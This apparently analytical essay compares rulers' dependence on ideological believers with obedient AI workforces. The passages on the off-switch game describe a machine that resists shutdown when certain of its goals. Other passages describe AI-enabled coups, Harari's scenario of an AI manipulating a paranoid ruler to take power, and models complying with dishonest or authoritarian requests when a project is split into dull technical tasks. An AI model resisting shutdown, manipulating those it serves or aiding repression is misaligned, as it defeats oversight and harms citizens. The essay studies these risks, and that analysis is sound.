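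Igor Girkin, also known as Strelkov, is a former officer of Russia's security service who commanded Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine in 2014. As Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Kritičar Kremlja koji je ratovao u Bosni osuđen na četiri godine zatvora* recounts, he wanted full mobilisation to make sure Russia won the war. He called Vladimir Putin a nonentity and urged him to hand power to someone capable. Putin had reasons to avoid mass mobilisation, which would have affected families who had so far ignored the war, and he needed to be free to decide what counted as victory.

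Police arrested Girkin in July 2023, four weeks after the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow. In January 2024 a court sentenced him to four years for inciting extremism. Ведомости's *Экс-министр обороны ДНР Игорь Стрелков снова не смог выйти из колонии* (2026) reports that the charge concerned two posts from May 2022, one about soldiers' pay and one about Crimea. The authorities had left him free for more than a year after he wrote them. In June 2026 a court again refused to ease his sentence, though he may be out in 2027. He has remained critical of Russia's leaders in prison, writing in an undated letter that the country has no way out while the same people stay in charge. Jauns.lv's *Strelkovs no cietuma aicina gāzt Putinu un visu režīmu* describes the letter, which his supporters published.

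Girkin's four-year sentence was lenient by Russian standards. In April 2023 a Moscow court gave the liberal politician Vladimir Kara-Murza 25 years for opposing the war. Russia's official ideology is looser than China's, so Girkin judged Putin less by any text than by the national cause Putin invoked. But his case resembles Ibn Saud's trouble with the Ikhwan in that both rulers tolerated believers for a long time and acted when those believers, or others like them, had become hard to control.

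### What a change of line costs

A ruler may need to change policy many times over a long reign. Suppose each change has a 5 percent chance of making a particular believer refuse to go along. The chance that he accepts ten changes in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the chance that he refuses at least one is about 40 percent. Over twenty changes, it rises to about 64 percent. Likewise, if twenty senior believers decide independently on a single change, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one refuses.

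Some believers are more rigid than others, however, and the rigid ones leave first. If half of them had a 10 percent chance of refusing any given change and the other half would accept anything, the average chance of refusal would still be 5 percent at the start. But only 33 percent would refuse over ten changes, and each remaining believer would have, on average, a 2.6 percent chance of refusing the eleventh. A ruler who has changed his line many times ends up with flexible men around him, even if he never deliberately chose them. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that believers refuse together, which would frighten a ruler more than occasional resignations.

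The Nazi–Soviet pact tested a whole movement in this way. Communists around the world had spent years organising against fascism when Stalin's government signed a non-aggression treaty with Germany on 23 August 1939. Harry Pollitt, who led the British Communist Party, published a pamphlet supporting the war against Hitler. Moscow then instructed communists to oppose the war, and Pollitt gave up his post in October rather than agree. About twenty of the French party's seventy-odd members of parliament left the party. In the Soviet Union, cinemas stopped showing *Alexander Nevsky*, a new film about a Russian prince who defeats German knights.

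Hardly anyone in the Soviet Union objected in public, because Stalin had recently had hundreds of thousands of people shot. The public refusals came from countries where Stalin couldn't arrest people, so they are a poor guide to how many communists disapproved. When Germany invaded in 1941, the film returned to cinemas and Pollitt got his post back. He had been useless to Stalin for nearly two years because his views had hardly changed.

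### Why rulers still arm believers

Rulers still arm believers. Hitler used the SS, which recruited for ideological commitment, against the SA. Iran's revolutionaries set up the Revolutionary Guards in 1979 because they distrusted the shah's old army. Communist governments from Russia to Cuba have posted party officials, called political commissars, in army units to watch over the commanders.

The best evidence that this works is Levitsky and Way's *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022). Of the 355 autocracies since 1900, they identify twenty that came out of a social revolution, meaning that a mass movement violently overthrew the old regime, the state collapsed, and the new rulers set out to transform society. Of these twenty, 71 percent lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19 percent of the others, and their annual rate of breakdown was barely a fifth as high. The difference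 remains when Levitsky and Way control for income, growth, oil and type of regime. Even other party regimes collapse more than twice as often in any given year as revolutionary ones.

Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues studied regimes from 1900 to 2015 in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* and reached the same conclusion. They found that revolutionary autocracies lasted an average of nearly 40 years, compared with 15 for other autocracies, according to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020).

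Levitsky and Way think that ideology starts the process that binds a revolutionary regime together, but that much of the cohesion comes from war. Ideologues in power confiscate land or export revolution when a cautious government would be looking for allies, and this provokes a violent reaction. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. The regimes that survive come out with a close-knit leadership and an army built from scratch by their own supporters, and the fighting has usually destroyed their rivals. Officers in such armies see themselves as partners in the revolution. Soldiers overthrew only two of the twenty regimes, those in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, and both had backed away from radical policies early on.

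Belief can even protect a ruler from rivals who hate him. After Lenin fell ill, Leon Trotsky was a war hero whom many saw as the natural successor, and he despised Stalin. According to Levitsky and Way, Trotsky and other dissidents might have succeeded had they challenged Stalin then, but they feared splitting the party while foreign powers threatened it. Trotsky pledged loyalty to the leadership that had shut him out, and in 1924 he told a party congress that the party was, in the last analysis, always right.

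His remark suggests why communist believers caused their rulers less trouble than the Ikhwan caused Ibn Saud. Communist doctrine included a duty to obey the party, so the leaders who controlled the party could usually decide what the doctrine required. China and Vietnam later brought back private business without losing power, although a communist of 1950 would have trouble recognising their economic policies as communist.

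These figures are about regimes, and a regime can survive after its ruler is removed by his colleagues, as the Soviet regime did when Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev. There are also only twenty cases. The new rulers soon lost a war in four of them (Finland, Hungary, Cambodia and Afghanistan), and in the last three their own radicalism had helped to provoke it. (Levitsky and Way do not count Nazi Germany as revolutionary, because Hitler came to power through existing institutions.) So believers can be very useful to an insecure new regime, but they can also lead it into a war it will lose.

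### Fascist prefects and the secret police

A ruler might expect believers to be keener than careerists to repress his enemies. Grau-Vilalta, Vicari and Xamo (2025), in *Feather-Handed Fascists*, tested this on Mussolini's prefects, who governed Italy's provinces for the central government. They matched the careers of 414 prefects with political police files on some 51,000 people. Then they compared how many new files were opened in a province when its prefect had joined the Fascist party voluntarily and when he was a career administrator.

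The loyalists' provinces opened about 15 percent fewer files. Prefects who had joined the party early account for the difference, while late joiners behaved much like the careerists. Grau-Vilalta and his co-authors found no sign that early members were less competent, had better postings or went easier on provinces near home. They think surveillance was partly a way for career officials to prove the loyalty that old Fascists had already shown. They also suggest that early members had a harsh reputation, which drove opponents underground.

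The evidence on job security is less consistent. Prefects who opened more files were less likely to be in their last posting. The researchers expected this reward to be smaller for early members, whose loyalty nobody doubted, but it was larger. They reconcile the two results by arguing that an early member needed fewer files to keep his job.

They also cite work by Luo and Zakharov and by Qian and Bai in which subordinates with credible loyalty repress less or carry out smaller purges. If this holds generally, some of the worst cruelty in a dictatorship comes from people trying to look like believers. But joining the party early is only a rough sign of belief. A man might have joined in 1921 because he admired Mussolini, or because his friends were joining. These studies also measure how loyalists treated other people, not how often rulers purge believers.

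### The believers nobody remembers

The five cases above all end in a break between a ruler and his believers, so they can explain why such breaks happen but can't show how common they are. Historians write about men like Röhm, while a commissar who inspected barracks for thirty years and then retired leaves little trace outside the files. Even among the Ikhwan, some stayed loyal to Ibn Saud.

Levitsky and Way add that revolutionary regimes purge their own elites less often than people think. They find no such purges in Cuba, Mozambique, Nicaragua or Vietnam. Even the great purges under Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot are doubtful evidence that believers were dangerous, because these rulers used them mainly to concentrate power and did not face serious threats of defection. Years after the Khmer Rouge fell, its foreign minister, Ieng Sary, admitted that the regime had invented conspiracies to justify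 its killings.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A ruler who expects trouble from rigid believers may never promote them, and those already in office may keep quiet after seeing a colleague punished. Their good behaviour then reflects the ruler's precautions as well as their loyalty.

Most believers probably give their rulers no trouble. The believers in these cases had followers, or were starting to organise some, and they wanted something the ruler had come to see as too damaging. A ruler can't always avoid changing his mind, but he can influence how believers organise and whom they obey.

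### Oaths, rivals and short leashes

A ruler can bind believers to himself personally. German soldiers had sworn to serve their people and fatherland. On 2 August 1934, the day Hindenburg died, the army had them swear unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. Some officers later gave this oath as their reason for refusing to join plots against him. The oath worked best on conscientious men, who were also the most likely to object to what Hitler was doing.

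After al-Siblah, Ibn Saud took control of how the doctrine was interpreted. He told the religious scholars that the community must obey him as its imam, or religious leader, and he banned meetings to discuss religious matters. This made it much harder for his warriors to gather and decide that he had renounced part of the doctrine, though he had not renounced any of it.

Rulers also set armed organisations against each other. The SS could destroy the SA because Hitler had let both grow, and the Saudi monarchy later kept a National Guard, drawn from loyal tribes, alongside the regular army. Commissars serve the same purpose inside a single force, but they are hard to add to an existing army. Levitsky and Way note that Kwame Nkrumah tried to do this in Ghana, and that the officers' resistance contributed to the coup that removed him in 1966.

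Iran's late Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, kept close control over his believers for more than three decades. Tiền Phong's *Kỷ nguyên hậu Ali Khamenei* describes how he personally appointed the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and the heads of its main branches, while his representatives inside the organisation oversaw its decisions. He also let the Guards grow. When US and Israeli airstrikes killed him in 2026, the force had around 200,000 active troops and a business empire that ran from construction to oil, according to The Straits Times' *Why Iran’s fate lies in the hands of its Revolutionary Guards*. Some of its factions rejected any negotiation with the United States, and others would consider anything that protected the Guards' own position.

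Khamenei's son Mojtaba inherited the right to appoint these commanders. As of August 2026, he had not appeared in public, and Israeli officials believed he was badly wounded. Former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures cited in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) thought the Guards might now dominate the country's key decisions.

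## Why an obedient machine suits a ruler better than a believing one

A subordinate may turn on a ruler because somebody offers him something better, as the vizier does in Egorov and Sonin's model, or because he thinks the ruler has strayed from the doctrine, as the Ikhwan thought Ibn Saud had. An obedient machine would gain nothing from such an offer and would not check the ruler's orders against the doctrine.

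### What a machine need not want

A human minister takes office with wants the ruler didn't give him. He has children to provide for, hopes to outlive the regime, and may think he could run the country better himself. The ruler has to manage these wants with wages and threats. The builders of an AI minister have some say in what it pursues. If they can make carrying out the ruler's orders its only goal, its ability doesn't threaten the ruler.

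*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) describes two ways AI might free autocrats from the trade-off between loyalty and competence, drawing on an article Gunitsky wrote with Bruce Schneier. AI could monitor subordinates, for example by detecting a change in a local official's spending without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. It could also replace subordinates. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, and that she likes this because they need no salary and won't get arrested. Gunitsky adds that they also won't run onto a live news programme with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

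But the ruler would also lose some of his usual means of control. He can take an official's family hostage or ruin the official's prospects under a successor, but he can't control a machine in these ways. If its builders gave it the wrong goals by mistake, pay and punishment won't fix that, and he will have to retrain it or switch it off.

A machine might also seek power even though no one intended it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discusses the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. As Stuart Russell, a co-author, had put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". By the same reasoning, a machine devoted to a doctrine would have a reason to seek control of the army, which could help it advance that doctrine. An obedient machine avoids this problem only if it also obeys an order to shut down.

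### One person's workforce

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain what such obedience could do for a ruler in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going. This dependence spreads power through society, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can refuse illegal orders. AI that could do all these jobs, including the physical ones, would let him manage without the people. An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one person over any law, office or institution.

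The paper is about AI far more capable than today's, which would be better than the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and public administration, and able to control robots that replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

The paper suggests that singular loyalty is unlikely to come about by default, because many people would press for military and government AI to put the law first. But a head of state is often also commander-in-chief, so he can plausibly insist that robot soldiers obey him. Specifying what a robot should do when authorities disagree about what is legal is also hard, and in a war scare officials may deploy the robots before anyone has settled the question. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army trains its robots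 to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first, and some of the robots carry out illegal orders as a result.

An autocrat would face less of this resistance. The presidents in the paper's scenarios have to overcome opposition from journalists and judges, whom a personalist ruler has usually subdued already. His main obstacle would be his own generals. Davidson and his co-authors think the leader of a successful coup could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI, and allies with any foresight would expect this.

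Singular loyalty is loyalty to a person, so an AI workforce that had it would follow the doctrine only because the ruler told it to. It would have accepted Stalin's pact with Hitler, which Harry Pollitt would not, and it would accept a twentieth change of party line as readily as the first.

Copies of one AI system also tend to behave alike. When human officials decide separately whether to refuse an order, one or two may refuse. Twenty copies given the same order in the same circumstances will usually all obey, but if one refuses, the rest may refuse too.

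### Who makes the arrest

Even when a camera recognises a dissident, someone still has to arrest her. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still rely on coercion however much AI improves their surveillance, and that the henchmen who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the compulsory dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that women kept defying the code in public, and that the cameras didn't keep millions of people from joining the uprising of January 2026. To survive, the regime needed men who were willing to shoot. It used live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

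Surveillance can even make more work for people. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million citizens, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 percent of the time. It would catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. At an hour per alert, checking the results of a single scan would occupy five officers for a year. If the regime let the system act without these checks, it would punish thousands of innocent people and might turn some of them into threats.

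The arithmetic alone does not support Anastasopoulos and Lian's conclusion that no amount of computing power can solve this problem. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would raise about ten false alarms in a population of a million, and a later AI might also do the officers' checking. They argue more convincingly that such accuracy is out of reach because citizens change their behavior to avoid detection and local officials falsify the data.

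Some coercion doesn't require an arrest. During the pandemic, China gave citizens coloured health codes that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to keep them from travelling to a protest. A few people at computers could do what had once taken roadblocks, although somebody still had to turn the depositors away.

To do without henchmen altogether, a ruler would need machines that could take a dissident from her flat alive, guard her for years, clear a square full of protesters and defeat any soldiers who changed sides. Other machines would have to repair them and keep the power stations running, because a technician who could disable the police robots would have as much leverage as a policeman who refused to leave the barracks. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an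 hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. They add that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

A partly automated force could still help a ruler greatly. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. A small robot guard that was certain to fire might also make the human police more obedient, because they would have to face it if they mutinied. Surveillance alone may already save some manpower. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, thinks it can reduce the Communist Party's reliance on human police, though he expects the unpredictability of China's population to remain the party's weak point.

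Lian's argument is strong today, when every ruler has cameras but no robots. It would be much weaker in the world that Davidson and his co-authors imagine. But a ruler who expects that world still has to keep his henchmen content until it arrives, and they may guess what he is planning.

### The people who maintain the machines

Gunitsky himself doubts that AI will get rulers out of the trap. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and their work is too technical for a ruler to judge. He and Schneier call these engineers the new digital praetorians, after the guard that protected Roman emperors and later sold the throne. The engineers could lie to a ruler as the vizier did, and would be even harder to check. If another mercenary column marched on Moscow, engineers who had made a deal with its leader could delay the alerts by a few hours.

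When IT specialists began to leave Russia after February 2022, the government gave them deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages. It couldn't know which few engineers it would need, so it had to try to keep all of them.

Most autocracies can't build the best systems and will have to rent them. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the large data centre that the United Arab Emirates is building in Abu Dhabi. As Gunitsky says, rulers have often hired foreign guards because foreigners have no relatives in rival factions. But a foreign supplier answers to its own government. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut off both models for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

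Davidson and his co-authors expect that AI will eventually do AI research too. A ruler could then do without the engineers, but he would have nobody left who could tell him whether the machines were really loyal to him.

### An agent with an off switch

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors use a simple game to show when a machine would let a person stop it, and the game also explains why a believing machine would not.

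Suppose a machine that runs the police is deciding whether to arrest a popular preacher. It can arrest him at once, in a way the ruler can't prevent. It can propose the arrest and wait for the ruler to either allow it or switch the machine off. Or it can switch itself off. The machine aims to do what is best for the ruler, but it isn't sure what that is.

In this invented case, the arrest is worth +10 to the ruler with probability 0.6, because the preacher is dangerous, and −20 with probability 0.4, because he is harmless and his followers will riot. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is

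0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks, and the ruler knows which case he is in, he allows the arrest only when it would benefit him, so the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine therefore does best by asking. More generally, let U be the value of an action to the ruler, relative to doing nothing. If the ruler always judges correctly, asking yields an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the most the machine could achieve alone. Asking yields strictly more whenever the machine assigns some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0, because the ruler's veto gives it information about its own goal.

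By contrast, an agent certain that the doctrine demands the arrest values it at 10 whatever the ruler thinks. Asking him is also worth 10 if he is sure to agree, and less if he might refuse, so the agent never gains by asking. It would treat his veto as an obstacle, like a power failure, and not as evidence about whether the arrest was right.

The result for the first machine depends on the ruler judging correctly. Suppose instead that he makes the wrong choice at the same fixed rate whether the arrest would help or hurt him. The table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and varies the machine's confidence.

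| Machine's confidence that the arrest is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a ruler who never errs | Error rate above which it stops asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

If the machine stopped asking permission, it would abandon the arrest at 60 percent confidence and make it in the other rows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the last row as a general result: a machine that is certain of what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

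They mostly study people who make mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of belief and error and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

A ruler might not be happy even with a machine that asks for his approval. It defers because it expects his veto to be good for him, so it may stop deferring if it concludes that he is senile, drunk or surrounded by flatterers. It also has less reason to ask as it learns what he wants. After thirty years of service, it could be like a devoted chief of staff who keeps the president from giving orders for his own good. A ruler would prefer an obedient tool, which stops when he tells it to even if it is sure he is wrong.

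A believing machine could also be unsure what its doctrine requires. It would then defer to whoever seemed to understand the doctrine best, possibly the ruler. It could therefore look obedient for years, until it trusted its own reading of the founding text more than the ruler's.

### Orders that people refuse

How readily machines obey is partly an empirical question. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared people and language models given the same kinds of dishonest instructions.

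In one experiment, AI models carried out fully dishonest instructions more often than people did, even though the people earned more if they complied. The instructions came from 390 participants, who wrote them for an agent who would report die rolls for them, at a cent for each point reported. Another 975 people acted as the human agents. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent. In a second task, participants earned money and then had to declare it for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. The machines carried out about 95 percent of the fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task, while human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent over the two tasks.

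The researchers also tried warnings. A flat prohibition on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. It usually reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

Repression depends on a great deal of dishonest paperwork. Someone has to backdate the warrant, and a doctor has to certify that a prisoner died of heart failure. If machines do these jobs, fewer people will be in a position to refuse. But the human agents in the experiments risked only a little money by refusing, while a policeman in a dictatorship may risk prison. He probably complies much more often than they did, so a ruler would gain less compliance from machines than these figures suggest. He would still save some of the cost of frightening people into it. (The models are also old, and their successors may behave differently.)

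Köbis and his co-authors also found that people were less honest when they could give a machine less explicit instructions. About 95 percent were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, compared with about 75 percent when they had to give a machine explicit rules and about 50 percent when they chose example data for it to learn from. When they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, about 15 percent remained honest. The dial let them get the machine to cheat without telling it how. Similarly, a governor who would hesitate to order beatings might be willing to give a machine the goal of having no protests in his province.

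The tax experiment should also worry rulers, because the machines in it helped people cheat a tax collector. A machine that obeys whoever is using it will falsify accounts for a provincial governor as readily as it carries out the ruler's orders. To be loyal only to the ruler, it would have to identify him and put his orders above the governor's.

### What current models refuse

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested more political requests on five newer models in March 2026. He wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians, such as building a surveillance system or spreading disinformation, and phrased the requests at six levels of difficulty. At the first level he asked directly, and at the last he asked for an ordinary change to a program whose code was plainly part of an authoritarian project.

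Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests. When asked to change existing code, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Claude, however, once refused to improve code for identifying dissidents and disrupting their activities.

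Other language models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human ratings. He also tested the models without special access. An autocrat with his own copy of a model could retrain it to refuse less, so these results are better evidence of what a provincial official could get from a commercial service than of what a determined government could build. Even so, they suggest that a ruler can already get a lot of help by dividing a project into dull technical tasks.

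A model that refuses to help with surveillance is a little like a true believer, because it puts its values above the user's orders. Those values come from the developer, so a ruler would like such a model even less than one that believed in his own doctrine. Elected governments can object too. When Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused to let the United States government use the company's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

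### What developers will build

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, expects developers to choose AI whose main goal is to follow instructions over AI with values of its own, both because they love power and because mistakes would be easier to correct. Developers who give a powerful machine its own values have to get them right the first time, because it may resist any later change. If the machine is made to follow instructions, they can replace an instruction that turns out badly.

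Even a ruler who sincerely believes in his doctrine has a practical reason to prefer an obedient machine. He can order it to pursue the doctrine, then correct it if he has described the doctrine badly or if it carries out a passage in a way that would have horrified the founders. An autonomous agent would pursue the same doctrine, but he couldn't correct it. So he has little reason to choose a believing machine while he is alive, trusts his own future judgement and has time to give the orders.

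Herd's prediction is about developers, who have so far compromised. The models Hall tested follow most instructions but refuse some. A ruler who rents one of them gets a machine that obeys him within limits set by a foreign company. Those limits give him a reason to want his own machine, but not to fill it with ideology.

A ruler may not mind if a machine's loyalty is only simulated, so that it behaves loyally because its makers trained it to and feels no gratitude, shame or affection. Much of the loyalty around him is simulated already, and he can't know what his ministers feel either. He needs to know whether the machine will keep behaving loyally in circumstances its makers never tested, such as a civil war, and he can't learn this from years of good service in peacetime.

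The machine's lack of attachment could also help a rival take control. An old bodyguard recognises the man he has served and may die for him even after he has lost everything, but a machine has to identify the ruler by his voice, his face or a set of codes. A rival who could pass these checks would not have to bribe or convert anyone, and the whole workforce would obey him as faithfully as it had obeyed the ruler.

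## How a ruler could lose control without choosing to

A ruler can correct an obedient AI only if he knows what it is doing. Without that knowledge, he could keep every legal right to command his AI systems and still have little influence over how they govern.

### Two million decisions a day

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but he will usually let it stand if the subordinate is much better informed and wants roughly the same things, because his own choice might be worse. Aghion and Tirole point out that a president has real authority over only a small number of the decisions his executive branch makes.

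In their model, a ruler and his subordinate both look into a set of possible projects. Let E be the chance that the ruler learns which project suits him best, e the chance that the subordinate learns which he would like best, and α the chance that these are the same project. If the ruler knows his favourite, he chooses it and gains B. If only the subordinate has found anything out, the ruler approves whatever he proposes, which is worth B to the ruler with probability α and otherwise nothing. The ruler's expected gain is

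E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of his own research.

Leaving aside the effort of looking into things himself, he would gain (1 − α × e) × B by raising E from 0 to 1. He therefore has less reason to make that effort when his subordinate is well informed and usually agrees with him.

The table gives an invented example in which the two agree nine times in ten, B is 1 and the ruler's research costs E²/2.

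| How often the subordinate has an answer | How often the ruler finds out for himself | How often the subordinate's choice prevails | How often the outcome is one the ruler would not have chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 46% | 32% | 3% |
| 80% | 28% | 58% | 6% |
| 90% | 19% | 73% | 7% |
| 100% | 10% | 90% | 9% |

If the top row describes a human minister and the bottom row a machine that replaces him, the machine is no less loyal than the minister. But the ruler looks into far fewer cases, so nearly three times as many decisions go against his wishes. He still has no reason to object, because his overall gain rises from about 0.65 to 0.9.

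In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates also work harder when their boss interferes less, which is one reason for a boss to give up formal authority. An AI presumably doesn't need this encouragement, so a ruler could keep all formal authority and still get good work from it. But he would lose real authority anyway if he had too many decisions to review or too little time for each.

Suppose a ruler's private office can review 200 decisions a day while the government's AI systems make two million. The office sees one decision in 10,000. If it picks cases at random, it will quickly notice a fault that affects 1 percent of decisions, because about two examples will turn up every day. A fault that affects one decision in 100,000 would spoil 20 decisions a day, but the office would see an example only about once every 500 days.

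Some rare decisions matter a great deal, such as who commands the garrison in the capital, and the office can ask to see all of those. But it can't list in advance every kind of decision that might turn out to matter, and it will probably need another machine to search the two million decisions for important ones it didn't anticipate.

### Who writes the guidance

The other 1,999,800 decisions each day follow standing guidance. In a state with an official ideology, this guidance is likely to be the doctrine, because the regime has already written it down at length and few officials would dare propose anything else. The doctrine might then govern most of the country's daily life more consistently than it did under human officials, who took bribes and made exceptions for relatives.

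As long as the ruler can rewrite the guidance and the machines follow the new version, they are still not pursuing the doctrine autonomously. In one respect he has more control than earlier dictators had. Stalin needed years and many arrests to change how his officials behaved, while a ruler with obedient machines could change two million decisions overnight.

China already supervises some algorithms by asking how they work, although the regulator can't read every recommendation they make. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a March 2022 rule for large platforms whose recommendation systems could affect public opinion or help people to mobilise. The platforms must file key details of these systems with the regulator and update the filing when the systems change. A major update can trigger a security review.

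Rewriting the AI's guidance is hard because a ruler can overlook rules that also need to change. For example, a ruler who taught that private trade was exploitation might now want foreign investors, so he changes the investment law and the schoolbooks. But the foreigners' factories need local suppliers, and the AI systems that approve bank loans still treat those suppliers as exploiters because nobody thought to change the lending rules. He may not find out until the investors complain.

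When the ruler hears the complaint, he can find out what kind of system he has by ordering the banks' machines to lend. If they obey, the doctrine had been governing credit only because he wasn't paying attention. An autonomous ideological agent would look for a way to keep refusing the loans. Until he gives that order, the suppliers can't tell which kind of system they are dealing with.

An inattentive ruler could also leave the guidance unchanged for the rest of his life. The doctrine might then last as long as if he had given it to an AI as a permanent goal, although he or his successor could still end it with one order.

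### When taking power back gets expensive

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) apply the competence-control dilemma to AI, crediting the idea to Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl (2020). People delegate to agents who know more than they do, but an agent who knows far more is difficult to monitor or overrule, and may end up with more power than the person who delegated. This resembles the loyalty-competence trade-off, except that it can arise even when the agent has no ambitions, because a ruler would still be unable to judge the machine's work.

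Wuttke and his co-authors add that delegation to AI becomes harder to reverse as governments cut the human staff who did the job. If a ministry employs 10,000 people who know how to run schools, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year without being replaced, about 3,500 will be left after ten years and 1,200 after twenty. The ruler would still have the legal authority to take back control after twenty years, but he would have few people to carry out his decree.

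How hard it is to take authority back affects how much a ruler can really decide. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a boss can take authority back only with great difficulty, and so does it only when the subordinate's choice is bad enough to justify the trouble. Their political example is impeaching a president. A ruler might switch off the schools' AI over one offensive history book if doing so meant a month of confusion, but he would tolerate many such books if it meant two years without exams.

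Wuttke and his co-authors call this pattern "failure by success", because the machine's good results lead people to depend on it. Their evidence comes from a survey experiment in Britain, in which people read descriptions of AI in tax offices, welfare offices and bail hearings. Efficiency gains raised respondents' trust in government but lowered their sense of control, and both fell sharply when the description stressed problems such as irreversible dependence. The respondents were citizens of a democracy judging their own influence. An autocrat might be more alert to losing control, because it could get him killed, or less alert, because fewer people would dare to warn him.

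### Tiberius on Capri

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks an AI could take over a dictatorship by managing what the dictator hears. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he writes that no popular revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them, the same pattern as in Svolik's count of fallen leaders. He argues that when one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the empire, and that paranoid rulers are easy to manipulate. He advises rulers like Putin and Maduro not to rush to embrace AI.

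Yuval Noah Harari thinks democracies are better protected than autocracies against an AI that manipulates their leader. In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI which had learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, whereas in an autocracy it would need to manipulate only one man. *The easiest way for an AI to seize power*, by katxwoods, reproduces a passage from his book *Nexus* that describes the AI as "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius".

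Tiberius became emperor in AD 14 and spent most of his last decade on Capri. Sejanus, the commander of his guard, stayed in Rome, controlled much of the news that reached him, and turned him against members of his own family. According to the ancient historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia eventually sent a trusted slave to him with a letter warning that Sejanus was plotting. In AD 31 Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who died the same day.

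Tiberius freed himself from Sejanus because one letter reached him by a route Sejanus didn't control, and because he had someone else, Macro, to put in charge of the soldiers. Tacitus reports that Macro had Tiberius smothered in AD 37. A ruler whose letters, telephone calls and soldiers all depended on the same AI would have no independent route for a warning and no one else to put in charge of the soldiers.

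Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a hostile review of *Nexus*, objects that Harari overrates AI's ability to persuade and underestimates how hard it is to change people's beliefs. This may be a good reply to his fears about whole populations, but a manipulator who controls a ruler's information needs less persuasion. If the ruler's only report from the eastern province is that the garrison is loyal, even a stubborn and suspicious ruler may leave its commander in place. The review's complaint that Harari ignores countermeasures is more damaging, since rulers have had thousands of years of practice guarding against scheming courtiers.

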